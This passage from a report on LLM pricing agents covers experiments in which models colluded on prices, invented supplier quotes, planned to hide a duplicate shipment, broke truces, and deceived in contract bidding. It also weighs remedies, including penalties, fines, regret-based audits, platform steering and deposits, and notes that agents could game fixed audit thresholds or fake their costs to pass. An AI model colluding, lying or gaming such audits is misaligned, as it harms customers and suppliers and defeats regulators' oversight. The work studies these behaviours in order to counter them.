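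Making one seller short-sighted is not enough to protect customers. When one GPT-5-mini seller was patient and the other was short-sighted, the average price was still 2.00. Bichler and colleagues found that language models also raise prices when competing against simple undercutting rules, by setting a high price for the rule to follow.

Setting the discount factor to zero would also harm the rest of the business. The agent would never restock, because it would treat a can that costs 1 dollar today and sells for 2.15 dollars next week as a pure loss. It would have less reason to be honest, too. Suppose a 3-dollar refund keeps a customer who brings in 50 cents of profit a week. An agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.95 values that future profit at 9.50 dollars and gains by giving the refund, while an agent with a discount factor of zero does better by keeping the 3 dollars.

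A firm could avoid some of these drawbacks by using one program to set prices that maximise current profit and another to manage stock and customers with a longer view. Tying the reward to today's share price would not have the same effect. Spagnolo found that share-based pay helps managers collude, because as soon as a manager undercuts, investors foresee a price war and the shares fall.

### Penalising high prices

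The designer can keep the profit goal but subtract a penalty when prices are too high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared such a penalty with two other measures. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 periods in the standard two-seller market, prompted with either the profitability wording or the undercutting wording from Fish and colleagues.

The first measure warned the agents in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The second subtracted expected damages from each agent's profit without telling the agents about the formula. The third added another seller, which chose a random price close to 1.47 each period. Garra ran each combination seven times and averaged prices over the last 50 periods.

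| Measure | Price with profitability wording | Price index | Runs above the competitive price | Price with undercutting wording | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

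The competitive price in the last row is lower, at 1.39, because a third seller makes the market more competitive. Adding this seller had the largest effect, but it changes the market rather than the agent's objective.

The warning lowered prices with the profitability wording, although most runs stayed above the competitive price. With the undercutting wording, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. Garra reports that the warning left no statistically significant gap between the two wordings, but about a quarter of the narrowing came from the higher prices with the undercutting wording. Each condition had seven runs of one model, so such differences may be due to chance.

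The penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharges, with older overcharges counting less. The probability starts at 2 per cent and rises once the average price over 25 periods is more than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra based the penalty on a model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, but fixed fines do not.

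Garra's formula gives a detection probability of 66 per cent for two firms that stay at the monopoly price. Each earns 0.337 and loses 0.163 to the penalty, leaving 0.174, which is less than the competitive profit of 0.223. But colluding at a lower price is still more profitable than competing. If both firms charge about 1.65, each keeps 0.269 after the penalty. The agents ended up well below that price, perhaps because they never found it, so a more capable pair might earn more under the same penalty.

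The formula also requires the competitive price, which Garra could calculate only because the experiment's demand and costs were known. If each unit cost 1.20 instead of 1.00, firms competing honestly would charge about 1.65. A regulator still using the old figure would take about a tenth of each honest firm's profit. Two firms colluding at 1.65 with the lower cost would face the same penalty.

### Giving weight to customers' benefit

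A reward that includes customers' benefit doesn't require a competitive price. Suppose the reward of each agent in Lee's market is its own profit plus a fraction *w* of customers' total benefit. Raising the price alone by a small amount costs customers that amount on every unit the firm sells, so the best price for an agent acting alone satisfies

$$p - 1 = \frac{\mu(1-w)}{1-q}$$

If all four raise their prices together, customers lose four times as much, but fewer of them leave each firm. The best common price for the four agents satisfies

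$$p - 1 = \frac{\mu(1-4w)}{1-4q}$$

The two prices are equal when *w* equals *q*, each firm's share of customers. This happens at a weight of about 0.247 and a price of 1.25. With that weight or more, the agents gain nothing by raising prices together. The weight has to be accurate, though, because at 0.20 the best common price is still about 1.70.

Preventing lies requires the agent to put a much larger weight on others' interests. Any saving from an invented quote comes directly out of the supplier's revenue, so an agent that counts a quarter of the supplier's loss still keeps three-quarters of the gain from lying. The gain disappears only if the agent counts the whole loss. An objective that adds only customers' benefit to profit would leave out the supplier's loss entirely.

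In a real shop, the designer would also have to measure how much customers benefit. The designer could use sales volume or satisfaction scores as a proxy, but an agent could raise a satisfaction score by misleading customers about what they had bought.

### Telling the agent not to collude

Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion but didn't explain how. With this instruction, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.04, compared with 2.31 without it. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, adding the instruction reduced the average price from 2.09 to 1.44.

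This effect is much larger than the effect of Garra's warning. In another experiment that Lee summarises, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion at all. The experiments used different models, markets and wordings, so one success is poor evidence that such instructions work in general.

GPT-5-mini also went further than the instruction required, charging almost exactly its cost when competing firms in this market charge 1.47. An agent that does not know the demand formula cannot tell which prices are competitive and which are collusive, so pricing near cost is a safe way to obey. Customers benefit while such prices last, but a real shop has to pay rent and wages out of its margin.

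### Does the profit instruction cause lying?

A clean test of whether the profit goal causes deception would change only the words about profit and count the lies. *When Agents Collude* (2026) contains suitable prompts, which describe an AI investment manager in three ways and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. In the neutral version, the manager's job is to act in the company's interest. In the second, its only purpose is profit. The "ruthless" version also encourages it to lie and break laws. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the profit goal. More lying in the third would not show that profit alone was responsible, because that version also encourages lying.

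Other experiments compare incentives, permission and orders to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a 2026 paper, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash lied often when told to but much less when it only had an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied often in both cases. The prompts that told the models to lie also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order.

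In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for contracts deceived in more than 84 per cent of cases even when the prompt did not mention deception. Permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not help them win. In longer contests, one group of models won 80 per cent of the time without permission and 66 per cent with it. Removing a phrase like "whatever it takes" from the prompt might therefore reduce lying, but agents that lie by default would probably still do so.

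The kind of financial pressure may matter less than expected. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested simulated online sellers under pressure from platform fees, a price war or financial distress. When reputation was the only check on dishonesty, dishonest sellers earned about 3 to 4 per cent of profits under all three pressures. But because every condition was stressful, the result does not show how sellers would behave with a more modest goal.

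### Training against both

Differences between successive Claude models in the vending tests suggest that training can change how a model behaves without changing the stated goal. A model that stops colluding may still lie, so a developer has to train against collusion and lying separately.

Measuring how often a model lies is not a sufficient test, because a model that lies as often as before but convinces more people does more harm. In the experiments on conflicting incentives, fine-tuning on examples graded for deception made lies more successful in control dialogues but did not clearly change how often the model lied when it had an incentive.

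Training an agent against collusion also requires choosing the right behaviour to penalise. Penalising high prices again requires knowing the competitive price, and penalising notes about price wars could remove only the notes. A developer could instead force price cuts during training and penalise the agent for responding more strongly than current profit justifies. This would not remove high prices that don't rely on punishment. The training would also have to include copies of the agent, because Tran and Yu's agents enforced high prices only when they met their own copies.

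### Why a firm may not limit its own agent

A firm that limits its agent bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to customers and suppliers. Suppose one of two sellers tells its agent not to collude and the agent charges 1.04, as GPT-5-mini did, while the rival chooses its most profitable response. The first seller earns about 0.033 a period and the rival about 0.078, compared with 0.223 each under ordinary competition. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that an authority may be unable to verify whether they have.

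Giving weight to customers costs a firm less profit. If one firm in Lee's market gives them a weight of 0.25 while the others maximise profit, it charges about 1.27 and its profit falls by 5 per cent. Its rivals' profits fall by 8 per cent because it takes some of their customers. These figures assume that the rivals are competing. Where prices are already high, the firm would also give up its share of the extra profit from those prices.

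Honesty has a similar cost when rivals lie. If a competitor saves 850 dollars a year on sodas by inventing quotes, the honest firm has to charge more or earn less, unless suppliers reward its honesty with better terms.

Firms have a much better reason to adopt the limits that help them collude. In Spagnolo's model, owners choose bonus contracts because hiring a profit-maximising manager would destroy the collusion their firm profits from. The model assumes that rivals can see each other's contracts. An agent's prompt is private, so a cap on its reward may be a less credible commitment. But an authority that encouraged firms to cap their agents' rewards could help them overcome that problem, especially if it published the caps.

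## Can market rules and audits make collusion and deception unprofitable?

A regulator, platform or exchange can make misconduct less profitable for every firm at once, so that no firm has to restrain its own agent alone. The simplest way is to impose a fine. In Lee's four-firm market, each firm earns 0.2011 a period at the monopoly price and 0.0815 at the competitive price, so colluding is worth about 0.12 a period. A fine removes that gain if the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it is more than 0.12.

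### How large must a fine be?

If a regulator detects collusion in 10 per cent of periods, the fine must exceed 1.20, or about six periods of monopoly profit, to make collusion unprofitable. A fine equal to the gain from one period would remove only a tenth of that gain on average.

If the chance of ever catching the cartel is 10 per cent, the fine must be much larger. Collusion gains each firm about 12 over 100 periods, so the fine would have to exceed about 120, but the firm has earned only 20 in total. Raising the fine beyond what a firm can pay doesn't deter it any further, so past that point only better detection helps.

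Detection also produces false accusations. Let *p* be the probability of fining a colluding firm in a given period, *f* the probability of fining an honest one, and *F* the fine. An honest firm then also expects to pay *f* × *F*, so the fine deters collusion only if

$$(p-f)\,F \ge 0.12$$

If *p* is 10 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent, the fine must be about 1.50. Honest firms then lose 0.03 a period, more than a third of their profit. If *f* is 5 per cent, the fine must be 2.40, and honest firms lose more than they earn. Most accusations may be false even when the test is fairly accurate. If one firm in ten colludes, a test with *p* at 10 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent will accuse nine honest firms for every five guilty ones.

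Garra's penalty took 1.6 per cent of profit from sellers with the undercutting wording, even though they charged 2.8 per cent less than the competitive price on average, because prices sometimes rose above the competitive level. Forced price cuts can also mislead, so *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* compares how prices recover after a cut with what random pricing policies would produce.

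### Published rules with real penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested escalating fines on language models. The models ran two firms, which chose how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that cost less to make was different for each firm. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms made.

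If the firms in this market competed, each would make about 47 units of its speciality and 27 of the other product, and earn 1,444 dollars a round. If they divided the products instead, with each making 60 units of its speciality and none of the other, the price would rise from 63 to 70 dollars and each would earn 1,800 dollars a round, 356 more than by competing.

The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion, market division and output restriction, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a simple program enforced a rulebook that the researchers had fixed before each run.

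The program checked whether the firms changed their output together, whether their quantities stayed unusually similar, whether one firm dominated a product and whether a firm specialised in one product. It first issued a warning. If violations continued, it imposed fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits against their fines by diversifying. The program recorded every step in a log that could only be added to. Each round, it showed both firms their own status, their rival's status and how to recover.

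The larger these fines are, the less reliable detection has to be. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 dollars is 630 dollars, which deters a firm only if the program imposes it in at least 57 per cent of the rounds in which the firm colludes. The program would have to impose a 100 per cent fine in only one in five of those rounds.

The researchers sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and dominance exceeded the competitive level.

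| Average result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Combined profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier by 1.28 compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the written ban. Both differences exceed one within-condition standard deviation, which is large by convention. The tier fell in all six tested combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban lowered the average tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

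### What the fines may have missed

The experiment's main weakness is that the tiers measure almost the same things that the program punished, so agents could improve their scores without lowering prices. If both firms gradually cut their competitive output of each product by 18 per cent, the price would rise to 70 dollars, as it does when they divide the products, but neither firm's share of any product would change. The tier would be 0, and each firm would earn 1,582 dollars instead of 1,444. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Lower profits are some evidence that the firms competed more, but the fines are also deducted from those profits.

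The enforced rules also gave agents more information than the ban did. The notices included advice to firms to "diversify across commodities", so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions. Sending the same notices without collecting fines would separate the two effects.

The threat of fines alone did not stop the firms from behaving in ways that triggered the program's penalties. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers did not run the program on agents known to compete, so it is unclear how many of these firms were colluding when it acted.

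### Auditing a seller's own data

A regulator can check, without relying on market shares, whether each seller responds sensibly to its rivals' prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test based on swap regret. For each price a seller has charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller could have earned by always charging a single other price instead, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The seller passes if this shortfall approaches zero over time.

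A small example shows why the auditor examines each price separately. Two sellers have no costs and can charge 1, 2 or 3 dollars. One customer arrives each period and buys from the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if their prices are equal. In 50 periods both sellers charge 3 dollars, and in another 50 both charge 1 dollar. Each seller earns 75 dollars at the high price and 25 at the low price, for a total of 100.

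Suppose a seller varied its price and earned 100. It would also have earned 100 by always charging 2 dollars, and no other fixed price would have earned more, so it has no regret about the best single price. But it would have earned 125 if it had charged 2 dollars whenever it charged 3 and kept its other prices the same, so it does have swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that a rival can manipulate pricing programs into charging high prices if they have no regret about the best single price but do have swap regret.

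If every seller passes the swap-regret test, prices should be competitive once they settle, according to Quanta Magazine. The test does not require evidence that anyone made a threat. The rival in the earlier example that priced at random against a learning program would fail it, because it earned an average of 0.125 but could have earned almost 0.50 by always charging slightly less than the learner.

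However, the test can't distinguish a seller that is avoiding retaliation from one that has made a mistake. The following table applies the test to examples from the four-seller and two-seller markets.

| Conduct | Seller's profit | Best profit at rivals' actual prices | Audit | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sellers charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Pass | No |
| Four sellers hold 2.05 for fear of a price war | 0.20 | 0.355 | Fail | Yes |
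| Four Gemini sellers stay at 3.00 | 0.03 | 0.54 | Fail | No |
| Four sellers always add 0.50 to their cost | 0.121 | 0.129 | Fail | No |
| A slow seller leads at 1.63 | 0.237 | 0.252 | Fail | No |
| A fast seller follows at 1.54 | 0.291 | 0.291 | Pass | No |

If a regulator tolerated shortfalls of up to 10 per cent, the slow leader and the sellers with a fixed mark-up would pass the audit, but the Gemini sellers, who overcharge by mistake, would still fail. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that the audit flags sellers with bad algorithms as well as those that learn strategies like tit-for-tat. The audit is therefore a better basis for ordering a firm to fix its program than for fining it as a cartel member.

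The test can also fail a seller for a sensible investment. A new shop might set a low price to attract customers who will return later. If the auditor counts only the current period's profit, the low price looks like a mistake.

### What the auditor needs to know

Sales data show what a seller earned at the price it charged, but not what it would have earned at other prices. The original test therefore requires the seller to choose prices partly at random, so that every permitted price has some chance of appearing. If a seller charges 1.50 in one of every 20 periods, the auditor can use those periods to estimate what that price would have earned in the others. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or a copy of the market, and sellers can use private information about demand.

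The 2025 version no longer requires every price to have a chance of appearing. Instead, the auditor calculates the highest regret compatible with the data. This figure could be high for the Claude and Gemini agents in Lee's market, because they almost stopped changing their prices and would leave little evidence about how other prices would have performed.

The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that a program can pass the audit by pretending its costs are higher than they are. In the two-seller market, sellers with a cost of 1.00 could claim a cost of 1.20 and pass while charging 1.65, the competitive price for the claimed cost. Each would earn about 30 per cent more than under real competition. Invoices could expose the false claim, but only if the regulator can check that they are complete.

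### Can regulators ban signals between algorithms?

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that stopping sellers' programs from exchanging any useful information would interfere with competitive learning. A regulator might try this if sellers coordinate by watching one another's prices.

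Some researchers call information valuable if using it lets a player earn more than the best fixed action would. They prove that a program without swap regret can't always avoid generating such information. For a broad class of opponents, there are games in which the history of play never gets close to an outcome without valuable information.

This is a good argument against banning everything one program could learn from another's prices, but it does not show that the problem arises in every market. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a fixed action that earns as much as its strategy, so the players need no valuable information. Hartline and colleagues cite research in which simple learning programs reach the Nash equilibrium in some markets with Bertrand competition. The theorem also has little bearing on a narrower rule against sharing confidential data, such as the limits on RealPage.

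### Auditing agents that should cooperate

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also uses regret to detect collusion, but it audits teams of language models that are supposed to work together. The tasks include scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and moving patients between hospitals. The auditor calculates how much each agent lost compared with the best action available to it, then checks whether a suspected group lost less than everyone else. A separate model reads the agents' messages and rates them for signs of collusion.

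In one experiment, two agents in each team had a private channel but were not told to collude. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team compared with runs without the channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, because at least 11 models would show such an advantage about one time in three even if the channel had no effect. Only two models showed a clear increase in suspicious messages.

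Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, so an audit of messages alone would wrongly flag them as having caused harm. Other pairs gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, and a message audit would miss them. An audit of actions can wrongly flag a lucky pair as colluding.

This method doesn't apply directly to competing sellers. It requires a shared goal, a way to calculate what each agent could have achieved, and a known group of suspects. It would suit a company whose purchasing, warehouse and delivery agents should all serve the same business.

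### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

A platform can make price cuts more profitable by showing cheaper products to more customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) tested this idea in simulations where Q-learning algorithms set sellers' prices. The results suggest that steering customers this way can benefit both them and the platform, but that the platform may have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally.

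Lee's market helps explain why past prices matter. Suppose the platform shows only the cheapest product, or all of them if their prices are equal. When the firms all charge 2.05, one that cuts its price to 1.80 gets every customer who still buys and earns 0.55, instead of the 0.355 it could earn without this rule. But the rule also makes any later price war more damaging to the firms, because prices would fall almost to cost and profits almost to zero. The rule raises the lowest discount factor that sustains the high price only from 0.56 to 0.64, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would still keep its price high.

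Now suppose the platform lets the firm that cuts its price keep its exclusive position for ten periods, even if rivals match the cut. The delay in retaliation raises the threshold to about 0.96, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would cut its price.

During those ten periods, customers could be slightly worse off than under the cartel, by the measure of customer benefit that Lee uses. The price would be lower, but they would see only one of the four products. Listing cheaper products first would preserve more choice but weaken the reward for cutting prices.

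A platform that takes a percentage of sales may not want lower prices, because it earns about 20 per cent more from Lee's four firms at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. It would gain from steering only if lower prices attracted enough new customers or sellers.

Adding a seller worked best in Garra's experiment, but for a regulator, adding a real seller is harder than adding a line to a prompt, because someone has to stock the goods and bear the losses. Garra also warns that prices below the competitive level may be a sign of too much pressure.

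### Limiting speed and information

Limits on how often sellers may change prices work well against price leadership. If the slow and the fast seller in the earlier example could both change prices only once a day, at the same time, neither could respond before the other, and the price would fall to the competitive level of 1.47.

Such limits do little against patient firms that punish price cuts. If a firm values money next year 10 per cent less than money now, prices in Lee's market would have to stay fixed for more than five years at a time before the threat of a price war stopped deterring price cuts.

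A limit on price increases alone could stop merchants from resetting their prices every night. If the merchants in the earlier example could raise prices only once a week, the price would stay at 15 dollars for the other six days, and the average would fall from 17.50 to about 15.36. However, honest sellers would also have to wait to pass on higher wholesale prices. These figures are illustrative and don't come from tests of the rules with learning agents.

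Hiding rivals' prices has more experimental evidence behind it, and roughly halved the price index in Bichler and colleagues' tests. It is difficult in a shop open to the public, because a rival's program can usually see anything customers can. Having sellers use different models also lowered average prices in all seven of Lee's mixed markets, but profits sometimes rose. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that reviewing prices before sellers post them works differently across models.

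### Rules for trading programs

In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price. If nobody can see the orders until the auction runs, a trader can't mislead others by displaying a large order and then cancelling it, which is known as spoofing. Spoofing becomes possible again if the exchange publishes expected demand in advance and still allows cancellations.

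Batch auctions are unlikely to stop informed traders from jointly placing smaller orders. The Kyle market already works like a batch auction, because the market maker combines all orders and sets one price, yet Dou and colleagues' Q-learners still traded less in it than competing traders would.

Cancellation rules can directly reduce the profit from spoofing. In the earlier example, spoofing earns an average of 16.50 dollars if the false order has a 5 per cent chance of trading. A rule that kept orders open for longer and raised that chance to 30 per cent would result in an average loss of 1 dollar.

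An exchange could instead charge about $17.40 to cancel an order of that size. But an honest market maker that cancels 20 such orders for each one that trades would pay about 7 cents in fees per share traded. It would have to widen its spread to recover the cost, which would make trading more expensive for all investors.

Trading halts give people time to stop a malfunctioning program after a sharp price movement, but the two-cent movement in the spoofing example would not trigger one. A halt might not end a price war between Q-learners either, because they would still have the last price in memory when trading resumed. The spoofing calculations show the direction of the incentives, but programs that learn from experience might find other ways around the rules.

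### Making false claims costly

When nobody can check a claim, a deposit can replace it with a promise that costs money to break. In the earlier forecasting game, a manufacturer exaggerated demand because its supplier paid for any unused capacity. Suppose the manufacturer instead reserves capacity and pays a deposit of 37.50 per unit, which is refunded for each unit it buys.

With an ordinary forecast, the manufacturer does best by reserving 235 units. One more unit would have a 60 per cent chance of earning it 25 and a 40 per cent chance of costing it 37.50, so the manufacturer would gain nothing on average. If its forecast is 50 units higher, it reserves 50 more, so the reservation reveals its true forecast.

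| Arrangement | Capacity | Manufacturer's expected profit | Supplier's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, no deposit | 205 | 5,050 | 2,850 |
| Report exaggerated by 50 and believed | 255 | 5,842 | 2,225 |
| Reservation with a deposit | 235 | 5,125 | 3,075 |

Both firms earn more with the deposit than when the manufacturer tells the truth without one. The language models in that experiment could send only free reports, so how they would use a deposit is unknown. To set the right deposit, the supplier also has to know roughly how uncertain demand is.

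Deposits are less practical against invented quotes. The false soda quote was worth perhaps 850 dollars a year. If a supplier has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the lie, the buyer would have to put down a deposit of 8,500 dollars to make lying unprofitable, far more than the 500 a vending agent starts with.

Verified quotes make detection almost certain. Each supplier could sign its quote digitally so that other suppliers can check that it is real. But suppliers could then monitor one another's prices and punish any supplier that undercuts the rest. An intermediary could reduce this risk by confirming only that the buyer has an offer of 1 dollar or less, without naming the supplier. A buyer could still mislead by leaving out a condition, such as a minimum order, unless the intermediary also checked the offer's conditions.

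Nakamura and colleagues tested a related measure on language models. False information from a colluding group spread significantly less when agents checked claims against shared records instead of trusting messages from other agents. This worked because the false claims that had helped colluding agents most were hard to verify. The agents belonged to cooperative teams, but the same reasoning should also apply between firms.

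Delivery records can prevent lies about goods in the same way. If the carrier confirms each delivery and software compares it with the invoice, an agent can't profit by hiding a duplicate shipment, as Grok 4.7 planned to do in the vending simulation. A platform could also hold a deposit from each seller and pay valid refunds itself, so an agent couldn't promise a refund and keep the money. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game in refunds, so a $150 deposit would have covered them.

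In the earlier test of simulated online shops, reputation left dishonest sellers with little profit. Reputation deters lying when a seller expects to lose more in future business than it gains from the lie. But a seller can escape a bad record if it can start again under a new name. If a good record is worth 10 dollars a week and takes 20 weeks to build, changing names costs about 200 dollars, and any lie that earns more than that is still profitable. Verifying identities or requiring a deposit from new sellers would raise that cost.

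Review systems should let customers and suppliers report broken promises, but should not let rivals rate one another on whether they kept a price agreement. A public record of the truces that Opus 5 broke in the vending simulation would have helped its rivals find more dependable cartel partners, at customers' expense.
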